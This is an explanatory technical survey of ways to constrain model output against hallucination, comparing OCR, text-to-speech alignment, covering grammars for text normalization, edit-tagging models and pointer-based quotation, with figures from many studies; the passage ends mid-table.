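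LightOnOCR-1B looped on 49 Arabic lines, and its character error rate on them averaged 6,894%, or about 69 errors for every character in the reference. CTC's length bound prevents output that long from an image of one line. The bound still allows a word to repeat five times, which was enough to count as a loop, so it does not guarantee that traditional systems will avoid short loops, although none were found in the test.

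The vision-language models' mistakes are also harder to notice. When they misread an Arabic word, the result was another real word 45% of the time, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract.

Gardella and colleagues compared vision-language models with traditional text-recognition systems on 175 documents from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional system. But Qwen's mean error rate was slightly higher than DocTR's, at 11.17% compared with 10.23%, because Qwen occasionally failed badly.

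Some of the vision-language models added names to lists of people, or replaced one person's name with another's even where the page was clear. For a historian of the dictatorship, an invented name could matter far more than many misread letters. The prompt for the general-purpose models included instructions not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages. Most models still filled an unreadable region with plausible words, which differed between models. They also corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 fixed "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but copied the misspelled "permamentes".

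### Restricting a trained model to one script

To prevent wrong-script text, Karamolegkou and colleagues imposed a fixed alphabet by barring every token that contained characters outside the target script, apart from spaces and permitted punctuation. They applied the rule at each generation step to models trained without it.

In Greek, the restriction raised the median character error rates of all five vision-language models by 12.0 to 74.7 points. In Arabic, the error rates of four of the models changed by less than 0.2 points, while DeepSeek-OCR's rose by 79.2 points.

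The size of the remaining vocabulary explains part of this. Qwen3-VL-2B kept 769 tokens under the Greek rule and 4,197 under the Arabic rule. But DeepSeek-OCR kept 3,426 tokens in Arabic, where its output collapsed, and only 862 in Greek, where its output degraded least. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore recommend testing such a restriction separately for each model.

Wrong-script text was already rare in Arabic, so the restriction also had little to prevent. Limiting characters can be harmless in a traditional recognizer, which learns with a fixed alphabet from the start, but severely damaging in these models, which learned to write with many tokens that the rule then removed.

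Adding a language model to a traditional recognizer carries a different risk, which is that its corrections can make the transcript worse. Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B correct each system's transcript without seeing the image. This improved four of the seven systems in Greek but worsened six of the seven in Arabic, where Kraken's median error rose by 4.5 percentage points from 3.1%.

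### How synthesized speech loses its place

In speech synthesis the source is a text, and a faithful system speaks every word of it once, in order. Many recent systems use a language model that writes audio tokens, each standing for a short stretch of sound. The audio tokens far outnumber the text tokens. *TADA* (Dang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 25 audio tokens and 3 text tokens per second, or about eight audio tokens for each text token.

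Such a model has no record of how much of the text it has spoken, so it has to keep its place through attention. In *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-Based TTS Models via Attention Guidance*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) found that a few attention heads in the middle layers of one model, CosyVoice2, learn to follow the text as the model speaks it. If these heads jump ahead, the model can skip words; if they return to an earlier phrase, it can repeat it; and if they lose their place, it can produce speech that isn't in the text or fail to stop. Texts with repeated phrases are especially difficult because several places look alike.

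The model has more chances to lose its place in a long text. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-Form Text-to-Speech*, had Qwen3-TTS-0.6B read customer support conversations aloud, ten times for each prompt. The word error rate in the worst of the ten runs was 5.4% for prompts under 500 words and 35.2% for prompts above 1,500 words. The average over all runs rose from 2.7% to 16.6%.

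The researchers attribute this gap to two kinds of failure, which they define as runs of at least 10 missing words and runs of at least 20 wrong or added words. Other errors were equally common in short and long prompts.

Evaluators usually measure such errors by transcribing the synthetic speech with a speech recognizer and comparing the transcript with the original text. If the recognizer invents words, evaluators may wrongly attribute them to the synthesizer. Dang and colleagues chose NVIDIA's Parakeet over Whisper for this reason.

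### Giving each piece of text its own sound

A synthesizer can avoid losing its place by predicting how many audio frames each sound in the text should last, then filling those frames in order. If the three sounds in "cat" last 4, 9 and 5 frames, the output has exactly 18 frames. The system cannot return to an earlier sound or continue after the last one, and it can skip a sound only by giving it no frames. Dang and colleagues note that such systems are stable but often sound less natural than language models.

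TADA, a text-to-speech system, keeps the language model but pairs each text token with exactly one vector that describes its sound. At each step the model produces this vector and the number of frames between it and its neighbours, and a separate decoder turns the result into audio. A ten-token text therefore gives ten vectors, whatever the model's weights are. The structure guarantees the number and order of the vectors, but not that each one produces the right sound for its token, so a wrong word remains possible.

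Dang and colleagues, most of whom work at Hume AI, counted outputs with a character error rate above 15%, a level they associate with skipped, added or unintelligible speech. TADA had none, while FireRedTTS-2 had 41, Higgs Audio v2 had 24 and VibeVoice 1.5B had 17. If the count covers both test sets, which contain 2,090 samples in total, the 95% upper limit on TADA's true failure rate is about 0.14% for similar short texts.

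Models can also reach high accuracy without one-to-one pairing. Index-TTS2, which generates audio tokens without it, had a lower character error rate than TADA's smaller version on both test sets, 0.31% compared with 0.73% on one and 0.23% compared with 0.55% on the other. On longer, more expressive speech, TADA's larger version had an error rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.51% for a competing system. TADA's voice also sometimes drifted away from the intended speaker, which keeping the text in order does not prevent.

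### Constraining attention during generation

Developers can also correct an existing synthesizer's attention without retraining it. Attention-constrained inference sets some attention weights to zero so that the heads that follow the text stay close to their expected position. This makes the model less likely to lose its place in the text, but the other heads can still attend to the whole text and the model can still output any audio token.

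Wang, Durmuş and colleagues compared this constraint with a more selective version called LACI, which divides the text into equal sections and counts how many steps the model takes on each. LACI reports a skip if the model moves past a section much too quickly and a hallucination if it stays far too long. It then goes back to where the problem began and tries again from a new random starting point, with the constraint on until the model has passed the difficult place. The table gives the word error rate for the worst of ten runs.

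| Prompt length in words | No constraint | Constraint always on | Constraint only after a detected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 5.4% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 6.5% | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 11.2% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Above 1,500 | 35.2% | 11.5% | 3.4% |

Leaving the constraint on helped with long prompts but caused errors in shorter ones that the model had previously read correctly. The selective version avoided these errors because it did not change successful readings.

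It also worked well on a larger version of Qwen3-TTS, but not on the longest prompts with another model, VoxCPM2. On prompts above 1,300 words, 70% of VoxCPM2's runs contained a long skip or hallucination. The selective method reduced this to 57% and the permanent constraint to 34%. The method limits the number of retries, so some failures can remain even when the software detects them. The study comes from Argmax, which employs its authors.

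### Training toward alignment

A third approach trains the model to follow the text more closely and leaves generation unchanged. Wang, Du and colleagues measure alignment by finding the forward path through the attention weights with the largest total. Suppose the model generates three audio tokens from two text tokens, and their attention weights on the text tokens are (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The best path stays on the first text token for two steps and then moves to the second. Its weights add up to 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.3 out of a possible 3, which gives a score of 0.77.

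Training CosyVoice2 to raise this score lowered its word error rate on difficult Mandarin texts from 13.6% to 11.5%. In a second method, the model also learned to predict which text token it was speaking and how much of the text it had covered. This lowered the rate to 10.0%. On another set of difficult texts, the rate fell from 10.2% to 6.7%. On ordinary texts from the first collection, it barely changed, from 1.94% to 1.90%.

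*AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues, 2026) adds a CTC-based alignment term to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The term applies to the better output in each pair. In a test on 706 English sentences, the number with severe content errors, meaning at least four wrong, missing or added content words, fell from 31 (4.39%) to 4 (0.57%). The share with any content error fell from 29.75% to 11.33%.

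Much of this improvement came from the preference training, which brought the two rates down to 1.42% and 15.01% without the alignment term. The absolute figures for content errors are also probably too high, because about half of the detector's alarms were false in a sample that people checked. But human listeners ranked the three models in the same order.

More tightly focused attention did not always reduce errors, since a head can focus sharply on the wrong word. When Zhou and colleagues applied the alignment term to ordinary supervised training, the heads focused very sharply, but 28.61% of sentences still had content errors, almost as many as before. Adding attention-constrained inference to one such model raised its error rate from 15.58% to 61.9%.

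Zhou and colleagues conclude that alignment is best learned in training rather than imposed during generation, but their lowest error rates came from doing both. Adding the inference constraint to their best model reduced content errors from 11.33% to 9.63%, and only one sentence in 706 had a severe error.

Closer alignment did not make speech less natural in a listening test by Zhou and colleagues. When listeners compared pairs of recordings without content errors, 46.0% of the votes went to the model with the alignment term and 33.6% to the one with preference training alone. Wang, Du and colleagues warn, however, that hard attention constraints tend to make speech less natural, because speech is continuous.

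The alignment term helped much less on difficult texts. Zhou and colleagues also tested 500 long passages with tongue twisters, postcodes, phone numbers and hesitant speech. The model with the alignment term made severe content errors in 29.6% of them, compared with 33.2% for the model with preference training alone.

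## Rewriting text with limited edits and grammars

Text normalization turns written forms such as "£900" into the words a speech synthesizer should read aloud, "nine hundred pounds". Most of the output is already in the input, because only numbers, dates, abbreviations and similar items need rewriting. The same is true of correcting grammar and of splitting or joining sentences. A model that generates the whole text again can make a mistake at any word. Constrained systems can reduce this risk by keeping most of the text and limiting what goes into the rest.

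In *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, Sproat and Jaitly (2016) trained neural networks on Wikipedia text that Kestrel, Google's largely rule-based normalizer, had already converted. The networks handled about 99% of English tokens correctly, but they sometimes read "£900" as "nine hundred Euros", "60" as "six", and "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters". One of the networks used CTC, which limits the length and order of the output, but such limits don't prevent a model from replacing "pounds" with "euros", because "euros" isn't longer.

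The 99% figure is misleading because about 93% of the test tokens were ordinary words or punctuation. Only 37 tokens were amounts of money, and the larger CTC model misread four. Sproat and Jaitly called such models "unusable for any real application" because nobody can predict which new example the system will get badly wrong. A listener who can't see the text may not notice the mistake. Kestrel also makes mistakes, but it would not swap one currency for another.

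In *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) call these errors unrecoverable, meaning the listener gets a different message and cannot easily work out the right one. Reading "45 km" as "thirty five kilometers" is an unrecoverable error, while "forty five kilometer" is recoverable. To prevent unrecoverable errors, they added a training objective that required the network to reconstruct the written form from its internal states, but this made no significant difference.

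### Listing the legitimate readings

Their other remedy was a covering grammar, a set of rules that lists every reasonable reading of a written form. The neural model then only chooses among these readings. *Minimally Supervised Written-to-Spoken Text Normalization* (Wu, Gorman and Sproat, 2016) also describes using a grammar to list the readings and a statistical model to select one.

Take "4/5", which can be a date, a fraction or a rating. The system first identifies it as a single item that needs rewriting. The grammar then lists the readings:

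| Meaning | Permitted readings |
|---|---|
| Date, month first | "April fifth", "the fifth of April" |
| Date, day first | "May fourth", "the fourth of May" |
| Fraction | "four fifths" |
| Rating | "four out of five" |

The software stores the list of legitimate readings of "4/5" as a finite automaton. The model's first word can only be "April", "May", "the" or "four". If it writes "four", the next word must be "fifths" or "out". In "She gave the film 4/5", a good model picks "four out of five". It cannot write "five out of five", however likely that phrase is in film reviews. It can still pick "April fifth", because the grammar only ensures that the reading is legitimate, not that it is right for the sentence.

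Developers can write such a grammar by hand or learn much of it from examples. For number names, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues did the latter with about 300 examples and the values of the basic number words. The French for 97, "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", consists of the words for 4, 20, 10 and 7. Adding them gives 41, while 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 gives 97, so the program learns that French multiplies the first two. It can then apply the pattern to numbers it has not seen.

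How the software combines the grammar with the model's probabilities also matters. Suppose the grammar permits "one two three" and "one twenty three" for "123", and the model gives each sequence a probability of 0.4. It then gives stopping a probability of 0.5 after the first and 0.9 after the second, so the complete readings have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.36. If the software removes the barred options and rescales the rest at every step, stopping becomes certain in both cases because it is the only permitted option, and the readings tie. For a network trained without the grammar, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues therefore compute the original probabilities and then discard the barred options without rescaling.

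### What the grammar prevented

On about a million tokens of English, the covering grammar raised overall accuracy only from 99.17% to 99.22%, but it raised accuracy on measurements from 73.3% to 88.5%. Where the two versions read a measurement differently, the network alone made 453 errors and the network with the grammar made 75. Many of the 75 were harmless, such as "forty five minute" for "45 minutes". The network alone had such low accuracy on measurements partly because the test data grouped numbers and units in a way it had rarely seen in training.

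In the only unrecoverable error of the 75, the system read "4 kg" as "four grams" because the program had learned a faulty rule. A covering grammar thus guarantees only that the output follows its rules, so somebody has to check the rules. It can also permit an awkward reading, as when the model read "10000" as "one o o o o".

The larger gap is text that the grammar does not cover, where the network runs unconstrained. In a separate test on hand-corrected data, the combined system still misread the Roman numeral II as "the third" and, in rare cases, read "but" as "Sunday". Sproat and Jaitly's earlier filter matched "Rs.149", an amount in Indian rupees, but the system still output "six", probably because its search had not kept any path to the correct reading. The guarantee holds only if the software rejects any output outside the grammar, even when the search finds nothing else.

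The test portion of the hand-corrected data had about 540,000 tokens. After removing false alarms, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues counted 1,536 real errors for the network with its grammar and estimated about 3,600 for Kestrel. The neural system was more accurate overall, but it still made some errors that Kestrel never makes. *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (2022) describes another way to combine a neural model with a grammar. The grammar lists the possible readings and an already trained language model scores them in context, so the method does not require labelled examples.

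### Large language models and unrecoverable errors

Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023), in *A Chat About Boring Problems*, replied that unrecoverable errors are rare with large language models. They put 28 example sentences in GPT-4's prompt and took a majority vote over 20 outputs. Of 7,551 test sentences, GPT-4 got 108 wrong and Kestrel got 174 wrong. Nine of GPT-4's errors were unrecoverable, compared with one of Kestrel's.

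GPT-4, for example, misread "004913" as "four zero four nine one three". Kestrel's unrecoverable error was reading "9/11", which GPT-4 read correctly, as "nine elevenths". GPT-4 also changed "mooted" to "suggested" in a sentence that needed no rewriting. A system that rewrites only numbers and abbreviations could not make that change.

The reply is right about overall accuracy, but one unrecoverable error in about 840 sentences could still be too many for bank balances or medical results. The comparison may also have missed some errors, because the researchers checked Kestrel's output only where GPT-4 disagreed with it. They suggest that a few constraints on GPT-4's output could remove the remaining unrecoverable errors.

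*LastWords* (October 2026) reports that recent models such as Gemini have mostly solved text normalization for English. Problems remain in languages with less training data, and neither further training nor many examples in the prompt fixed them completely. Developers still write grammars for such languages, including one for Khmer in *THA* (September 2026).

Speech synthesizers still struggle with unusual written forms, even in English and Chinese. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (July 2026) tested synthesizers on dates, prices, abbreviations, product codes and formulas. The best one, Qwen's own, read 68.7% of the Chinese items and 65.7% of the English items correctly. The test does not distinguish unrecoverable errors from awkward readings. A covering grammar needs a written list of words to restrict, so it cannot correct a synthesizer that turns text directly into sound.

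Rule-based software can also fail badly on unusual forms. In *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), the normalizer WeText produced a reading of "$1,890.125375" that began "one thousand eight hundred and ninety point one dollars" and continued with "twenty five thousand three hundred and seventy five". Replacing WeText with GPT-4.1-mini resolved many such problems, but not all. Designers should therefore test a grammar on unusual inputs rather than assume its readings are correct because people wrote the rules.

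### Keeping, deleting and inserting

A developer can list the changes a system may make when joining two sentences, even though listing every acceptable output is impractical. *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) introduced LaserTagger, which gives each input token a tag that keeps or deletes it. The tag can also insert a phrase before the token, but only from a fixed list. Ordinary software then carries out the edits.

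A program builds the list by comparing the original and rewritten texts in the training data, collecting the phrases that appear only in the rewritten versions, and keeping the 500 most frequent. For joining sentences, the list includes "and", "but", "because" and the comma. This task also has a special tag that swaps the two sentences.

Malmi and colleagues give the example "Dylan won Nobel prize. Dylan is an American musician."

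| Token | Tag |
|---|---|
| Dylan | delete |
| won | keep |
| Nobel | keep |
| prize | keep |
| . | swap the sentences |
| Dylan | keep |
| is | insert a comma, delete |
| an | keep |
| American | keep |
| musician | keep |
| . | insert a comma, delete |

The first sentence becomes "won Nobel prize." and the second becomes "Dylan, an American musician,". Swapping them gives "Dylan, an American musician, won Nobel prize."

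Every word in LaserTagger's output comes from the source or its phrase list, whatever the model's weights are. If the source has n tokens and the longest listed phrase has p, the output can have at most n × (p + 1) tokens. In one of Malmi and colleagues' examples, a free generator changed "512 bytes" to "256 bytes". LaserTagger could make this change only if "256" were on its list.

These limits do not prevent changes in meaning. LaserTagger deleted "in no way" from a sentence stating that the postal service "was in no way responsible" for a plane crash, so the output stated that the postal service was responsible. Deleting "not" from "Take 5 mg daily, not 50 mg" leaves an instruction that lists both doses and rules out neither.

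A listed phrase can also add a false claim. Suppose the source is "Sales fell. The director resigned." Replacing the first full stop with "and" joins the sentences safely, but "because" invents a cause. The list for LaserTagger's summarization task includes "n't", which can reverse a statement. A developer could remove such words from the list and forbid deleting "not" and "no", but these rules would also block some correct edits.

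### Reordering and open insertion

LaserTagger can move text only through special tags such as the swap, or by deleting words and inserting words from its list. *Felix* (Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues, 2020) adds a pointer that can put the kept words in any order. Each kept word points to the word that should follow it, and the search prevents loops. A second model then fills any gaps.

In Mallinson and colleagues' example, "The big very loud cat" becomes "The very big old cat". The first model deletes "loud" and marks a gap for a new word. Pointers set the new word order, running from "The" to "very", then to "big", the gap and "cat". The second model fills the gap with "old".

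This last step can use the model's whole vocabulary, so FELIX lacks LaserTagger's guarantee about words. The source does not support "old", and the model could also insert an invented name in the same way. The architecture only confines new words to the gaps, where an evaluator can easily find them. In the four tasks Mallinson and colleagues studied, new words made up 9% to 17% of the text. They also tested a version that combines the pointer with LaserTagger's phrase list, which keeps the guarantee but can produce a smaller range of outputs.

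### Accuracy and training data

Both systems were competitive with the free generators of their time and needed far less training data. The table shows the share of sentence pairs that each system joined exactly as in the reference. The free generator is BERT2BERT, and the FELIX figures are for the version that predicts the size of each gap in advance.

| Training examples | BERT2BERT | LaserTagger | FELIX |
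|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | 63.9% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 450,000 | 54.5% | 47.3% | 52.9% |
| 45,000 | 42.1% | 38.5% | 45.5% |
| 4,500 | 3.4% | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| 450 | 0.0% | 12.3% | 17.0% |

With little data, a free generator has to learn to copy as well as to edit, while an edit model can copy from the start. This advantage also appeared in grammar correction, where 47% of LaserTagger's corrections were right after training on fewer than 4,400 sentences, compared with 6% for a free generator. However, the best system in a competition reached 70% after training on 100 million artificial examples and 2 million Wikipedia edits.

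Malmi and colleagues also examined the worst outputs of LaserTagger and their free generator. The free generator invented words, repeated phrases and stopped in the middle of sentences. LaserTagger made none of these errors in the outputs they examined, though it sometimes inserted a listed word that made no sense, as in "If you are play, find me". Both models could change the meaning by deleting words. Because the researchers examined only the worst outputs, these examples show which errors are possible but not how common they are.

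The advantage in training data matters less now, since GPT-4 learned text normalization from 28 examples in a prompt. Few studies directly compare edit models with large language models. *Comprehensive Evaluation on Lexical Normalization* (2025) compared three models that convert informal Japanese into standard spelling, including an edit model that fills gaps and a language model with 3 billion parameters. A standard dictionary contained 87.5% of the forms the edit model produced and 92.1% of those the language model produced. The edit model sometimes wrote nonsense words because it filled each position in a gap independently, much as CTC can write "I eight food".

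Systems that use a large language model can also limit edits. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) first detects which words in informal text need changing and then uses a language model to replace them. When the researchers added new Asian languages, most kinds of error became more common, but unnecessary changes did not. They think the separate detection step is the likely reason. Choosing the wrong replacement was still the most common error, since the detection step limits where the model writes but not what it writes.

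### When a short list can spell any number

*Thutmose Tagger* (Antonova, Bakhturina and Ginsburg, 2022) shows why a developer needs to consider how listed pieces combine. It uses tags for the reverse of text normalization, such as turning a speech recognizer's "one hundred thousand dollars" into "$100,000". LaserTagger would need every possible number on its list. Thutmose instead gives each spoken word a written fragment: "1" for "one", "00" for "hundred", ",000" for "thousand", and for "dollars" a "$" that moves to the front.

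About 2,100 fragments are enough for English, but they can also spell wrong numbers. The training data contained two ways to divide "twelve thousand seventy one":

| Result | twelve | thousand | seventy | one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,071 | 12 | , | 07 | 1 |
| 12071 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 120071 (error) | 12 | 0 | 07 | 1 |

Each fragment in the error is correct in one of the two divisions, but the model mixed the divisions and made the number about ten times too large. In 17,242 difficult Russian examples, Thutmose made 37 unrecoverable errors, compared with 45 for a free generator. The difference is too small to show that tagging prevents such errors. Thutmose correctly wrote "air canada 773" where the free generator wrote the more familiar "777", but its architecture does not guarantee this.

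A covering grammar avoids the problem because it requires the whole number to match the input. *Dynamic Context-Aware Streaming Pretrained Language Model For Inverse Text Normalization* (2025) describes a system in which a neural network marks where the numbers are and a finite-state grammar writes the digits. The network can still miss a number or mark the wrong words.

### Choosing by what can be listed

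A grammar is the best choice when developers can list all the legitimate outputs for a given input. This is usually possible for prices, measurements and dates. An evaluator can check the list by collecting correct outputs that the developers did not use to build the grammar and counting how many the grammar permits. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues' English grammar permitted the correct reading of about 99% of the tokens it matched. For tokens the grammar does not match, a bank might prefer to read the digits one by one or show the text on a screen instead of using a neural network to predict the reading.

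An edit model suits tasks where the necessary changes can be listed, even if there are too many acceptable outputs to list. LaserTagger's 500 phrases were enough to reproduce 85% of the reference outputs for joining sentences, 40% for grammar correction and 31% for splitting sentences. The system may be able to produce acceptable alternatives to some of the missing outputs. But if many of them need a name, a number or a new explanation, adding common phrases will not help much.

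Estimates of this coverage can also vary widely. For the same set of short summaries, Malmi and colleagues put LaserTagger's coverage at 89%, while Mallinson and colleagues put it at 17%. Developers therefore need to measure coverage on their own data, with the exact tags and phrases they plan to use.

Simplifying a legal letter for a child may require new wording in almost every sentence, which neither a grammar nor a short phrase list could supply. A free generator is then the practical choice, but the developer can still restrict the parts of the letter whose allowed content can be listed, such as amounts and dates. Software could replace each amount and date with a marker before the rewriting, reject any output in which a marker is missing or appears twice, and then restore the original values. This would protect the figures, but the generator could still attach a deadline to the wrong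 obligation. Koo, Liu and He (2024) enforce rules of this kind while a large language model is writing in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*.

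## Answering questions by pointing at source passages

When a document already contains the answer to a question, software can copy the whole answer, not just its amounts and dates. In pointing output, the model only names places in the source, and ordinary software copies the text there. The model may choose the wrong place, but it cannot change the wording.

### Returning line numbers

Suppose a leaflet about a medicine has four lines:

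| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | Adults should take 5 mg daily. |
| 2 | Do not take more than 10 mg in a day. |
| 3 | Patients with severe kidney disease should take half the dose. |
| 4 | Store below 25 °C. |

A patient asks how much an adult should take. The software sends the model the question and the numbered lines, and the model returns "1–3". The software ignores anything else in the reply, checks that every number is between 1 and 4, sorts the numbers, removes duplicates and copies those lines. If the model returns "7", the check fails, and the software can ask again or show nothing. (Developers can also prevent invalid numbers by restricting the model's tokens.)

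A source with n lines has 2^n possible selections, so this four-line leaflet has 16 permitted outputs, including the empty one. Each consists of whole lines in their original order, whatever the model's weights are. The check cannot detect a valid number that points to the wrong line, so if the model returns "4", the patient learns only how to store the medicine.

### Asking a model to quote

Telling a model to quote the leaflet exactly gives no such guarantee, because the model is still a free generator.

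*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) had models extract parents' concerns from interview transcripts and quote the parent's own words for each concern. Apart from spacing, 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations matched the transcript exactly, compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. Ignoring punctuation as well raised both the GPT and Gemini figures to 59.4%, so some of their changes affected only punctuation. The test used only ten transcripts. In *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which extracts facts from criminal court opinions, Gemini Flash 2.0 occasionally altered the text, particularly special characters and uncommon legal terms.

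Software can search the source for each quotation and reject any it cannot find. The remaining quotations are verbatim, but the user loses the rejected content unless the system tries again. An exact search would have rejected more than half of GPT-5.4's quotations in the interview test. A system that outputs pointers avoids this loss because a valid pointer always leads to real text.

A plain text search is also more reliable for this check than a second model. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect when a legal passage cites the wrong page. In 92% of the hard cases that contained a verbatim quotation and that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page, so a text search would have caught the error.

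### Quotations that software looks up

A system can also combine copied passages with a model's commentary. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes one that the engineering company Invetech was developing in 2024. Each paragraph-sized passage has a unique reference. The model writes commentary and, for each quotation, the reference and the text. The software discards the model's version of the text, looks up the reference and displays the original passage in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

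In a test of 60 questions with GPT-4, the blue boxes contained no invented text, as the design guarantees. The hallucination rate outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven cases to one. The design does not guarantee this drop, and the test is too small to show how far it would hold elsewhere.

Commercial systems now offer similar quotations. According to the documentation for Citations, a feature of Anthropic's Claude models, software splits documents into sentences. The model outputs compact pointers, which the software converts into quoted text and its location. In the May 2026 version of the documentation, Anthropic states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

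That guarantee covers the quotation but not the claim the model attaches it to. In the documentation's example, the model writes "the grass is green" and the software attaches the source sentence "The grass is green." The model could attach the same sentence to a false claim, or make a claim without citing anything. When developers ask for a list of values, Anthropic tells them to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither.

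The quotation matches the text that software extracted from the document, which may differ from the printed page. If that software misread "5 mg" as "50 mg", the system would copy the wrong dose exactly.

### Pointing at cells in a table

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to tables. In its method, SymGen, a language model writes ordinary sentences but refers to a table's fields instead of writing their values. In a report on a basketball game, for example, the model writes a reference to the field "visitor.city", and software replaces the reference with "Portland".

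The references also show which cell a number came from. A basketball table may contain 30 many times, so searching for "30" afterwards often finds the wrong cell. In 20 game reports, SymGen's references were correct more than 99% of the time with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program that searched for matching values was correct only 35% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 46% with GPT-4.

SymGen guarantees the value of each field the model refers to, but the model writes the rest of the sentence freely. It could write that Portland won when the team lost, or type a number itself instead of referring to a field. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) addresses the second problem. The software that displays the answer checks each number against the data and marks it as verified only if it passes. The model cannot add the mark itself.

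Visible references may not help readers catch mistakes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check game reports, some of which contained a planted wrong number. When the participants could see where each number came from, they decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors.

### Line selection in clinical guidelines

In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested line selection on questions that doctors might ask in acute care. The main test had 96 questions about short guidelines from University College London Hospital, which average 73 lines. A model first chose the guideline that best fit the question and then returned line numbers. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the model to copy out the relevant text.

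Recall here is the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, line selection had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.54, compared with 0.83 and 0.79 for prompted copying. Line selection missed fewer of the reference's words, but its answers were longer, averaging 109 words compared with 45.

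Part of this difference comes from the instructions. The prompt for line selection called for the maximum number of relevant lines, including any the model was unsure about, while the prompt for copying called for the minimum that fully answered the question. A fair comparison of the two output formats would use the same instruction for both. The reference answers also consisted of selected guideline lines, which favours a method that returns whole lines.

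Three clinicians who co-wrote the study then judged the answers against the original guidelines. They compared line selection with a third method, in which the model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question safely. They did not judge the ordinary copying method.

| Clinicians' judgment | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | 4.2% | 6.2% |
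| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The two kinds of addition together affected 29.1% of the line-selection answers. These additions were guideline text that the question didn't call for, not invented content. For example, the answer to a question about whom to contact about a patient with pancreatitis listed the right teams but also included clinically relevant sections on imaging and ongoing management.

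The absence of major omissions is encouraging, although with 96 answers the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as about 3%. The judgments are also somewhat subjective, since all three clinicians agreed on completeness for only six of the 12 questions they all rated.

### Longer guidelines

Line selection worked less well on long documents. Ive and colleagues also ran tests on cancer guidelines from an NHS trust in Somerset, which average about 3,200 words, and national guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, which average about 5,200. In one of the methods tested, one model drafts an answer from memory and a second copies guideline sentences that support, extend or correct it.

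| Guidelines and model | Method | Words per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somerset, GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted copying | 41 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| | Line selection | 147 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| | Draft first | 223 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| NICE, GPT-5-mini | Prompted copying | 69 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| | Line selection | 441 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| | Draft first | 193 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

Scores for Somerset are lower overall partly because clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, which copied text can't fully match. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini's line selection returned 441 words on average, while the reference answers averaged 28. High recall means little at that length, since returning the whole guideline would bring recall close to 1. A doctor in a hurry might not find the relevant sentence in such a long answer.

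Drafting first had the highest recall on the NICE guidelines with the other two models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. But the method's second model writes out the sentences itself, so their exact wording is no longer guaranteed. Having that model return line numbers instead would restore the guarantee.

Developers can also shorten the text before giving it to the model, by using software to select the sections most similar to the question. This raised line selection's recall on the Somerset guidelines from 0.57 to 0.65 and its precision from 0.23 to 0.30. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini's precision for medical terms rose from 0.21 to 0.46, but its recall fell from 0.94 to 0.72, probably because the software had removed some of the sections that contained the answers.

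### Marking the relevant words

A pointing system doesn't need a language model that generates text. The system in *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about computational linguistics papers using VerbatimRAG, an open-source program that searches for passages and returns exact extracts from them. It chooses the extracts with a token classifier, which labels each token of a passage as relevant or not.

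The classifier has 150 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. It reads the question and a passage together and gives each token a probability of being relevant. The software keeps tokens that score above 0.2, joins stretches no more than 20 characters apart, drops any shorter than 10 characters and copies the rest. Every word comes from the passage, but a stretch can begin or end in the middle of a sentence. A classifier could mark "take 50 mg" and leave out the "do not" before it, whereas a system restricted to whole lines would include those words.

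Recski and colleagues trained the classifier on about 21,000 pairs of questions and passages that a language model, Qwen 3.6 35B, had labelled. They tested it on 100 pairs that people had labelled. The main measure was F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, the best language model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
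| Qwen 3.6 35B, which labelled the training data | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7% |
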